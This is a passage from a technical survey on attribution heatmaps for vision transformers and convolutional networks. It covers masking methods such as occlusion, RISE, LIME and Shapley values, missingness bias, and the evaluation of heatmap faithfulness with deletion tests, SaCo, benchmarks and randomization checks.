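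AttnLRP's equal-split rule can give different relevance scores for the same product, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the software computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule first gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, then splits the pair's share into 6 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both sets of scores sum to 24. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three leave-one-out effects sum to 72, and no relevance map whose scores sum to the output can reproduce them.

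This problem arises in practice with linear attention, because without a softmax the software can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. You et al. trained a small linear-attention network on handwritten digits and explained it under both orders. The outputs were identical, but the two AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with the effect of removing each pixel. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both orders, but its correlation with the removal effects was −0.37, so independence from the order of computation does not guarantee faithfulness. Sending all relevance through the values, as HiLRP does, also gives the same result in both orders.

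You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, a text model with ordinary softmax attention. On short movie reviews, the correlation between a word's relevance score and the effect of removing that word was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, and most of the difference arose in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. With words removed cumulatively instead of one at a time, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

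## Heatmaps from masking patches

The most direct way to test whether a prediction depends on a patch is to remove the patch and run the model again. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any architecture. Nishankar and colleagues could apply all three masking methods they tested (occlusion, RISE and LIME) to all eight of their networks. Apart from the computation they require, the main problem with these methods is that an image with a hole in it is unlike the training data, so the output may change because of the hole rather than the loss of what was there.

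### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the class probability falls. If the region is a single patch, a map for ViT-B/16 takes 197 forward passes, one for the intact image and one for each of the 196 patches. A larger sliding window is common for convolutional networks. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel square across the image in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224-pixel image.

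Suppose that only two patches of the pelican photograph matter, A with the bill and B with the head.

| Visible patches | Probability of "pelican" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Covering patch A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, so A scores 0.3. Covering patch B lowers it to 0.7, so B scores 0.2. The scores add up to 0.5, but covering both patches lowers the probability by 0.8. Occlusion underrates both patches because each partly makes up for the other when the other is covered. If either patch alone were enough for the full 0.9, both would score zero.

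### RISE

RISE hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_n$, runs the model on each result, and averages the masks, weighted by the class score $f$:

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\,M_n(p)$$

Here $p$ is a pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the masks contain only zeros and ones, the score is the mean prediction over the masks that keep the pixel. In the example, with each patch visible half the time, A scores (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.75. A third patch with no effect would score 0.575, the mean of the four probabilities, rather than zero. RISE scores can therefore rank patches, but they don't measure the patches' contributions.

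A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, too many to switch on and off independently, and scattered changes to single pixels can disturb a network as adversarial attacks do. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask by drawing a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly and shifting it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per image for one convolutional network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still had noisy backgrounds. For ViTs, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, sampled 2,000 random subsets of patches instead.

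### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for masked copies. In the version that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used, one switches regions on and off at random in 1,000 copies, records the logit $y_n$ of the originally predicted class for each copy, and fits a linear model by ridge regression:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;\sum_{n}\Big(y_n - \beta_0 - \sum_j s_{nj}\,\beta_j\Big)^2 + \rho\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

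The indicator $s_{nj}$ is 1 if region $j$ is visible in copy $n$. The weight $\beta_j$ is region $j$'s score, and the penalty $\rho$ keeps the weights small. Regions can be patches or superpixels (irregular groups of similar neighboring pixels).

Fitting the four probabilities in the example without a penalty gives 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B. The fit isn't exact, because a linear model can't express that the patches partly replace each other. It predicts 0.975 for both patches together, while the classifier outputs 0.9.

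### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's profit among its members. Here the members are patches, and $v(s)$ is the class probability when only the subset $s$ is visible. With $d$ patches, the Shapley value of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s\,\not\ni\, i}\binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1}\big(v(s\cup\{i\}) - v(s)\big)$$

A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the probability from adding the patch, taken first over all subsets of the other patches of a given size and then over all sizes. Adding A to nothing raises the probability by 0.6, and adding it to B raises it by 0.3, so A's value is 0.45. For B the changes are 0.5 and 0.2, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference in probability between having both patches and having neither. Shapley values always sum to this difference, so they satisfy completeness. Patches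 with equivalent effects also get equal values, and a patch that never changes the output gets zero.

LIME's unpenalized weights agree with the Shapley values here only because there are two patches. If a coin flip decides whether to mask each of 196 patches, almost every mask leaves between 77 and 119 visible. But the Shapley formula gives the same weight to every subset size, including nearly empty and nearly complete images.

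Computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches would take $2^{196}$ model runs, about $10^{59}$. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) computed exact values for a ViT by dividing the image into only 16 large squares, which leaves 65,536 subsets. Finer grids require sampling. KernelSHAP, the usual method, runs the model on random subsets and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted regression, which would give the exact values if it used every subset.

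Sampling each subset together with its complement speeds this up, because Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary subsets. In the example, A's value is half of (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.6), or 0.45 again. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses the same property. Even with paired sampling, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed 300,000 to 1.2 million runs to converge for one image, which took between 30 minutes and two hours.

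### What it means to remove a patch

All these methods depend on what replaces a missing patch. A plain fill can itself be evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a gray canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches for ResNet-50, its predictions shifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, a distortion they call missingness bias. With a quarter of the image removed, most of its predictions had little to do with the original one. Filling the patches with the dataset's average color or with random colors gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left some of their content, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize an image after blurring all of it.

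The fill color also changes the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colors and compared the highest-scoring patches. The maps agreed with each other hardly more than random maps would.

A plain ViT allows a different kind of removal, because attention works with any number of tokens. One can drop the token of a missing patch after adding the position vectors, so that the remaining tokens keep their places. For software that needs a fixed number of tokens, masking the attention has the same effect:

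$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} + m_j\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if patch } j \text{ is visible}\\ -\infty & \text{if it is missing}\end{cases}$$

A missing patch then gets a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights still sum to one. Applying this mask in every layer gives the class token the same vector as removing the patch's token. Setting weights to zero after the softmax is not equivalent, because the remaining weights then sum to less than one. Dropping tokens doesn't work directly in Swin, because its merging steps need a complete grid.

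In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small ViT mostly kept its predictions when tokens were dropped, even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Black patches disturbed the ViT more than dropped tokens did, but less than they disturbed ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias, illustrating this with several example images. This claim is too strong, because the position vectors of the remaining tokens still reveal the shape of the gap, and two other studies found clear distortions.

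In one of them, Covert and colleagues removed random patches from the inputs of base-size ViTs trained on three datasets. With less than 25% of the patches missing, most kinds of removal worked well, including zeroed pixels and masked attention. Beyond that, the predictions moved further and further from those for the full image unless the team first fine-tuned the model on incomplete images. Jain and colleagues, however, had concluded that ViTs need no retraining, because a ViT trained with half of its patches missing behaved much like the original. Covert and colleagues saw the same pattern in accuracy as in the full set of class probabilities, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. But the two studies used different models and datasets, and robustness to missing patches may depend on both.

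Medical images seem to be a difficult case. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a ViT-B/16 correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. They measured this bias as the divergence between the model's predicted class frequencies on masked and intact images, where zero means no shift. On one of their three medical image datasets, it was 0.170 with black patches, 0.150 with masked attention and 0.097 with patches of the average color. Retraining on masked images reduced it to 0.027 or less on all three.

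Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and leaves the network unchanged, replacing its logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that masked images get the same class as the intact originals. This reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. The bias measure covers only overall class frequencies, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any particular masked image is sensible. The correction needs about a million parameters for a model with 1,000 classes, and they warn that it can overfit when there are many classes.

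### Training a model for missing patches

ViT Shapley, the method that Covert and colleagues propose, deals with missing patches by fine-tuning a copy $g$ of the classifier $f$. For each training image $x$, they choose how many patches to keep, with every number equally likely, pick that many at random, and train $g$ to reproduce the original prediction from the visible part $x_s$:

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, g(x_s)\big)\Big]$$

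$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Fine-tuning with masked attention worked about as well as fine-tuning with zeroed pixels, and both beat every method without fine-tuning. The way missing patches are marked apparently matters little once a model has learned to handle them.

The best possible $g$ outputs the average of $f$ over all images that share the visible patches. This treats absent patches as unknown instead of black or gray, which is reasonable but changes what the scores mean. Suppose $f$ relied only on the bill, and nearly all training images with this kind of water also contained a pelican. Given only the water, $g$ would output a high pelican probability, because the hidden part of the image probably contains a bill. The water would then get a positive Shapley value, even though replacing it in the full photograph would not change $f$'s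 output. The scores measure how much each patch helps predict $f$'s output, which can differ from how much $f$ depends on that patch.

### Predicting Shapley values with a second network

The second step trains another ViT, the explainer, to output a Shapley value for every patch and class in one forward pass. Covert and colleagues had no exact values to use as training targets. They relied on the regression behind KernelSHAP instead, with $v(s)$ now the output of $g$ for one class:

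$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,s}\Big[\Big(v(s) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in s}\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,y) = v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Here $y$ is the class, and the probability of drawing a subset $s$ is proportional to $(|s|-1)!\,(d-|s|-1)!$. In the two-patch example, the only subsets to fit are A alone and B alone, with increases of 0.6 and 0.5, but the two patches' values must sum to 0.8. Reducing both increases by 0.15 minimizes the squared error and gives values of 0.45 and 0.35. In training, the explainer also meets the constraint by spreading any difference from the required total equally over all patches.

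Covert and colleagues prove that the explainer's average error is at most $\sqrt{2H_{d-1}(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would reach, and $H_{d-1}$ is the sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}$, about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound justifies the training objective, but it can't be used to estimate the error because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown.

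They tested the method on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and MURA, a set of bone X-rays. Insertion is the average class probability as patches are added from most to least important, so higher is better. Deletion is the average class probability as patches are removed in the same order, so lower is better. The times are for ImageNette and cover all ten classes.

| Method | ImageNette: insertion | ImageNette: deletion | MURA: insertion | MURA: deletion | Seconds per image |
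|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.01 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 8.2 |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.81 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 1.6 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.007 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

The comparison somewhat favors ViT Shapley, because the scores come from $g$, the model used to train the explainer, while RISE and occlusion used zeroed pixels. But ViT Shapley also led in a test of how fast accuracy fell that used a separately trained model. Its advantage was larger for classes other than the correct one, where its insertion score was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order.

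The predicted values are still approximations. For the correct class, their correlation with converged KernelSHAP values was just under 0.8. Standard KernelSHAP took about 120,000 runs to reach the same accuracy. On 100 ImageNette images, the converged values had a deletion score of 0.589, clearly better than the explainer's 0.691 (lower is better).

Each new dataset also needs its own training, which took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 for MURA. Su and Luo left ViT Shapley out of their ImageNet localization tests because its explainer did not scale to 1,000 classes. They left it out of their faithfulness tests because it scored only 0.294 on ImageNette. That number is the insertion score minus the deletion score in the table, 0.985 − 0.691. It comes from a model trained to tolerate missing patches, so comparing it with scores from zeroing patches in an ordinary classifier's input is misleading.

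### Cheaper explainers

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed for training. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) keeps the classifier frozen and attaches a narrow side network that reads its intermediate activations. For a base-size ViT on ImageNette, this explainer has 2.4 million trainable parameters instead of 105 million. Predicting and explaining an image together takes 53 milliseconds, down from 95 with a separate classifier and explainer. The maps were about as good as ViT Shapley's, with insertion scores of 0.987 versus 0.984 and deletion scores of 0.795 versus 0.812. Training one shared network for both tasks instead lowered classification accuracy by 4 percentage points. The side network still learns from a model fine-tuned on masked images, so a patch can still get credit for what it reveals about hidden patches.

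*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) transfers the ability to explain from one ViT to another by arithmetic on their weights, so the resulting model produces patch scores in a single forward pass. Its reference explanations for ViT-B/32 come from KernelSHAP with 500 masked copies per image, whereas Covert and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands for convergence. ViT-B/32 has only 49 patches, which makes estimation easier, but some of the disagreement between predicted and reference maps may still be sampling noise in the reference.

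## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Researchers don't know which patches a trained classifier relied on, so they have to test heatmaps indirectly. They remove the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, compare the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object, scramble the network's weights, plant a known cue in the images, or ask people to predict the model's behavior. A heatmap method can do well on one of these tests and fail another.

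### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion scores given earlier for ViT Shapley summarize two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with RISE. The curves track the class probability as patches leave the image, or return to an empty or blurred one, in order of their scores. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scoring patches and $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the deletion score for $d$ patches is the average height of the curve:

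$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} p_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

In the earlier two-patch example, ranking the bill above the head gives the deletion curve 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 (both patches, the head alone, neither), which averages 0.53. Ranking the head first gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, which averages 0.57. The difference is small because every order starts and ends at the same probabilities, so a score means little without the score of a random order for comparison. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains a ViT classifier through separate object parts, reports deletion and insertion scores that beat a random order's by 15.7 and 16.7 percentage points, versus 12.0 and 10.4 for the best competitors.

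The random order matters even more in comparisons between networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that attention rollout on a very small ViT had less than half the deletion score of the heatmaps for two families of convolutional networks. Rollout may have identified the important regions, or this ViT may lose confidence faster no matter which pixels are removed.

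Su and Luo evaluated BiCAM with a faithfulness score that combines two removal orders, which can hide which order gives a method its advantage. They removed the 196 patches of ViT-B/16 one at a time. On ImageNet, AG-CAM had a slightly better area than BiCAM when they removed the most important patches first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). BiCAM led overall because it did better when they removed the least important patches first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better). That order favors a signed map, because the first patches removed are those the map scores as evidence against the class.

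### How the fill changes the ranking

Deletion tests replace pixels with a fill, and the choice of fill can determine which attribution method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using fills such as zeros, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill, and it was similarly unstable on a ViT.

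They also proved that, even for linear models, the heatmap that scores best depends on how the test changes the pixels. Suppose a model has weights 3 and 1, and two pixels have values 1 and 5. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 3 and 5 respectively, so a good heatmap should rank the second pixel higher. Adding random noise of the same average size to each pixel changes the output in proportion to the weights, so a good heatmap should rank the first pixel higher. In general, setting pixels to zero favors Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, while adding uniform noise favors saliency and SmoothGrad.

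Insertion rankings were much more stable across fills, but Picard and colleagues do not regard this as a strength, because insertion accumulates 80% of its score on images that are still far from anything in the training data. Methods that quickly bring the image back to normal therefore do well with any fill. Deletion accumulates 80% of its score while the images are still fairly normal. None of the common fills removed information well without also making the images abnormal, and the network confidently predicted a class for most images made entirely of fill.

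*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found a similar dependence in breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of rollout had the two best deletion scores with every replacement, but their order depended on the replacement. The paper chose masking the attention to missing patches as the most principled option. Masking does not remove the problem, though, because Sridhar and colleagues found that it can itself shift a ViT's predictions on medical images.

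Some recent methods optimize these scores directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking with the best difference between insertion and deletion, and tests it with more than one fill because the choice of fill affects the result. This is a reasonable way to find influential pixels, but a high score is weaker evidence that the heatmap reflects the model when the method was built to achieve that score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that, on DeiT-Small, attributions optimized without constraints could make the network predict the target class from an all-black image in 99.5% of cases. The optimization had found patterns that drive the network, much as an adversarial attack does, instead of evidence in the photograph. A constrained version reduced the rate to 0.1%.

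### Random heatmaps that score well

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested ten attribution methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B with three image datasets. They added a control that gives every pixel a random score. On four common measures based on cumulative removal, this control did about as well as some advanced methods, including the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, and sometimes beat them.

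A pixel-removal test can give even a random heatmap a good score, as happened with one photograph of a linnet. Its pixels were divided into ten equal groups by heatmap score, and the groups were removed cumulatively, highest scores first. Once the top 30% of pixels were gone, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9, whether the order came from Chefer and colleagues' method, raw attention or random numbers. Confidence stayed flat as the remaining pixels were removed, so all three heatmaps scored well.

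Wu and colleagues' result probably arose partly because the random scores varied from pixel to pixel. Removing a random 10% of pixels damages about 26 of the 256 pixels in every 16 by 16 patch, whereas removing 10% in the order given by a smooth heatmap leaves most patches intact. Mehri and colleagues and Covert and colleagues removed whole patches instead, and in their tests a random order did clearly worse than the best methods. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore a serious warning about pixel-by-pixel removal, but it does not show that every deletion test is useless.

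The four measures also gave conflicting rankings. Integrated Gradients came first on the three that start by removing the most important pixels, but last on the one that starts by removing the least important.

### The SaCo coefficient

Wu and colleagues' alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), removes each group of pixels on its own, with the others left in place. Let $s_i$ be the total score of group $i$, with the groups sorted from highest to lowest, and let $\Delta_i$ be the fall in the model's confidence when the image's mean value replaces that group. For each pair of groups, the higher-scoring one should cause the larger fall:

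$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has a larger effect than either of the others, which adds 0.3 and 0.5. The second group has a smaller effect than the third, although its score is higher, which subtracts 0.2. The differences in score add up to 1.0, so

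$$F = \frac{0.3 + 0.5 - 0.2}{1.0} = 0.6$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and random scores give 0 on average.

Wu and colleagues used SaCo to test which parts of attention-based methods matter. Last-layer attention scored 0.18. Combining the attention of all layers raised this to 0.25, while weighting last-layer attention by its gradients raised it to 0.38. Doing both gave 0.46. Gradients helped more than the extra layers, which fits the earlier objection that attention weights alone do not show whether a patch counts for or against a class.

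SaCo scores depend on the number of groups. The method that scored 0.46 with ten groups scored 0.60 with five and 0.37 with 20. The number of groups can also change how methods rank. A partial form of relevance propagation scored higher than ATTCAT, another attention-based method, with five groups (0.46 against 0.32) but lower with 20 (0.23 against 0.36). Because SaCo removes one group at a time, it also underrates groups that can replace each other, as occlusion does.

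The weighting also favors concentrated maps. If the three groups in the example had scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the pair in the wrong order would have a weight of zero, and the coefficient would be a perfect 1 even though the map had identified only the most important group.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues compares 13 methods on eight pretrained networks under one protocol. The networks are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, the convolutional hybrid MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. Every method explained the predicted class for the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks. The benchmark measures localization, faithfulness, stability, concentration and computing time.

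The table gives Pointing Game scores, measured against bounding boxes, for four of the networks. The times are averages over all networks to which the method applies. VarGrad takes the variance, rather than the average, of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Milliseconds per map |
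|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 480 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 21 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 40 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 24 |
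| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | 41 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | 57 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11,011 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 670 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1,488 |

A method's rank on one network only weakly predicts its rank on another. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 is the expected value for random ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

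Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow masking methods bring little practical gain. They base this on localization and stability, so someone who wants to know what happens when a region is removed may still have good reason to use occlusion despite its slowness. Small differences in the times mean little, since SmoothGrad was faster than saliency even though it computes several gradients and saliency computes only one.

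Attention rollout produced the most stable maps on ViT-B/16. Under small random changes to the image, its largest change was 0.09, compared with 0.19 for RISE and 2.69 for saliency. But rollout's maps were nearly flat, and their peaks fell inside the box hardly more often than a random pixel would. Stability alone doesn't show that a map explains anything, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

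### A faithfulness score that separates nothing

The benchmark's most widely used measure of faithfulness is Faithfulness Correlation. It replaces random sets of pixels, adds up the heatmap scores in each set, and correlates these sums with the changes in the output. The average correlations for the methods and networks were all between −0.072 and 0.085. A Friedman test found no evidence that some methods consistently ranked above others across the eight networks (p = 0.57).

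The settings explain much of this. Each set had 224 elements, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may hardly have changed. Each image also had only 20 sets, and correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers gives results with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores of individual images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, so a single image's score was almost entirely noise. Averages over 1,000 images are much more precise, so some differences within a network may be real, but no method did consistently better.

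Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration, which used fewer sets than the software's default of 100 to keep the computation manageable. A second measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes pixels in order of their scores. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and Nishankar and colleagues treat that result as inconclusive.

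They state other limits too. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size. With only eight networks, the statistical tests can confirm only large gaps between methods. Grad-CAM's stability on ViT-B/16 changed from 1.94 to 0.27 when they used different software and 100 images, although Grad-CAM++ was far less stable in both runs. They did not break the results down by class or run a test with human users.

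### Boxes, masks and a central blob

Grad-CAM's perfect Pointing Game score on Swin-B is less impressive than it sounds, because the bounding boxes are usually central and cover 59% of the image on average, so a random pixel often lands inside one. Nishankar and colleagues' stricter measure is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.51 on Swin-B, 0.60 on MaxViT-S and 0.55 on MobileViT-v2, though it had scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game on all three. A uniform map would score 0.18, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network.

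The score drops from 1.00 to 0.51 partly because the second measure uses a tighter target and partly because it counts the whole map instead of its peak. Swin's 7 by 7 grid also makes an exact outline hard to match. The mask-based measure still changes how the methods compare. VarGrad equaled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, and Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 was even clearer, at 0.27. The benchmark computed this measure only for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods.

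*HiLRP* adds a control heatmap, a fixed blob that is brightest at the center and the same for every image. The blob got a nearly perfect score in the Pointing Game and beat every real attribution method on two measures of overlap with the object, average precision and intersection over union. ImageNet-S objects are so large and central that a high score on these measures may reflect little more than a tendency to highlight the middle. *HiLRP* and the benchmark share four authors and many numbers, so their agreement on other points, such as the failure of Faithfulness Correlation, is not independent confirmation.

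The blob would score poorly on harder images with small objects near the edges, but localization would still not measure faithfulness. If a classifier recognized pelicans entirely by the water, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score zero on localization, while a misleading one that highlighted the bird would get a perfect score.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that comparing heatmaps with human annotations assumes the classifier relies on the same features as people. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that scoring heatmaps by their agreement with human attention can penalize a heatmap for correctly following the model's errors. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026)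 reports the finding stated in its title, but a larger model's heatmaps could fall outside the object either because the heatmaps are worse or because the model uses more of the surroundings.

### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector can produce a convincing outline of a pelican without any access to the classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 to catch heatmaps that likewise don't depend on the model. The first is to replace the network's weights with random values, layer by layer or all at once, and see whether the heatmap changes substantially. The second is to train a network on shuffled labels and compare its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method popular for its crisp images, failed the weight check.

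Several ViT methods pass the parameter-randomization test, meaning their explanations change when the model's learned parameters are randomized. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the attention layers of DeiT-Small from the top down, and the maps visibly degraded. *Keeping Parts Honest* randomized its model's class prototypes and then the fine-tuned layers, which reduced the rank correlation between part scores before and after randomization to zero on datasets of birds and aircraft.

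The test result can depend on how the two maps are compared. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity for its transformer by rank correlation and somewhat higher similarity by ordinary correlation. The measures differed much more in *qZACH-ViT* (2026). After full randomization, the maps built into its ViT had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which would indicate a clear failure, but the rank correlation between patches was negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

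Smooth maps without negative values always have a high cosine similarity, even when they rank the patches differently. For three patches, the scores (1.2, 1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.95, although their rankings are opposite. For both RISE and a gradient-weighted rollout, the maps from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity close to 1, but the patch rankings changed. *qZACH-ViT* interprets the two methods' strong deletion results with caution.

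*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out a popular measure of image similarity because similarity scores can stay misleadingly high. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens because some structure from the image survives when the upper layers are randomized.

The randomization check can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it does not show that the method describes the model correctly. For example, if the sign of every score in a faithful heatmap were reversed, the reversed map would change under randomization exactly as much as the original, so it would pass too.

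### Planting a known cue

If researchers control what a model can use, they know roughly what a correct heatmap should look like. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trained convolutional networks on photographs with captions written into them, and varied how often the captions were wrong so that the networks relied on them to different degrees. Testing a network on images without captions shows roughly how much it relies on them, and the heatmaps can be compared with that result.

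*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* applies a similar idea to a CLIP ViT-B/32. Each image contains both a digit and a picture of clothing, and is explained with two models, one that classifies the digit and one that classifies the clothing. Any difference between an image's two heatmaps must come from the models, because the pixels are identical. A method that only detected edges or highlighted the center would produce the same heatmap for both models. In the published examples, the highlighted patches move between the models, but four of the six examples are the images with the largest shift, so they show the best cases.

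Synthetic images allow tighter control. In FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset by Hesse and colleagues, a renderer draws cartoon birds from separate parts and can leave out a beak or a wing without leaving a hole. Nishankar and colleagues compare their own evaluation with six earlier ones, of which only FunnyBirds tests convolutional networks and plain ViTs under the same controlled conditions. Schaffer and colleagues also used synthetic images, in their case noise, to study inverted decoding maps.

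*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that high accuracy on synthetic data does not guarantee that a network uses the planted cue. Researchers therefore need to remove or change the cue and confirm that the prediction changes accordingly. Success on cartoon birds also may not carry over to photographs, where the evidence is spread over many overlapping cues.

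### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

A heatmap could pass all these tests without helping people understand the model. Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help, using 1,150 online participants. In the training phase, all participants saw images with the model's predictions, and most groups also saw heatmaps. Participants then predicted the model's output for new images, without heatmaps. A method's utility is the accuracy of people trained with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people trained without heatmaps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

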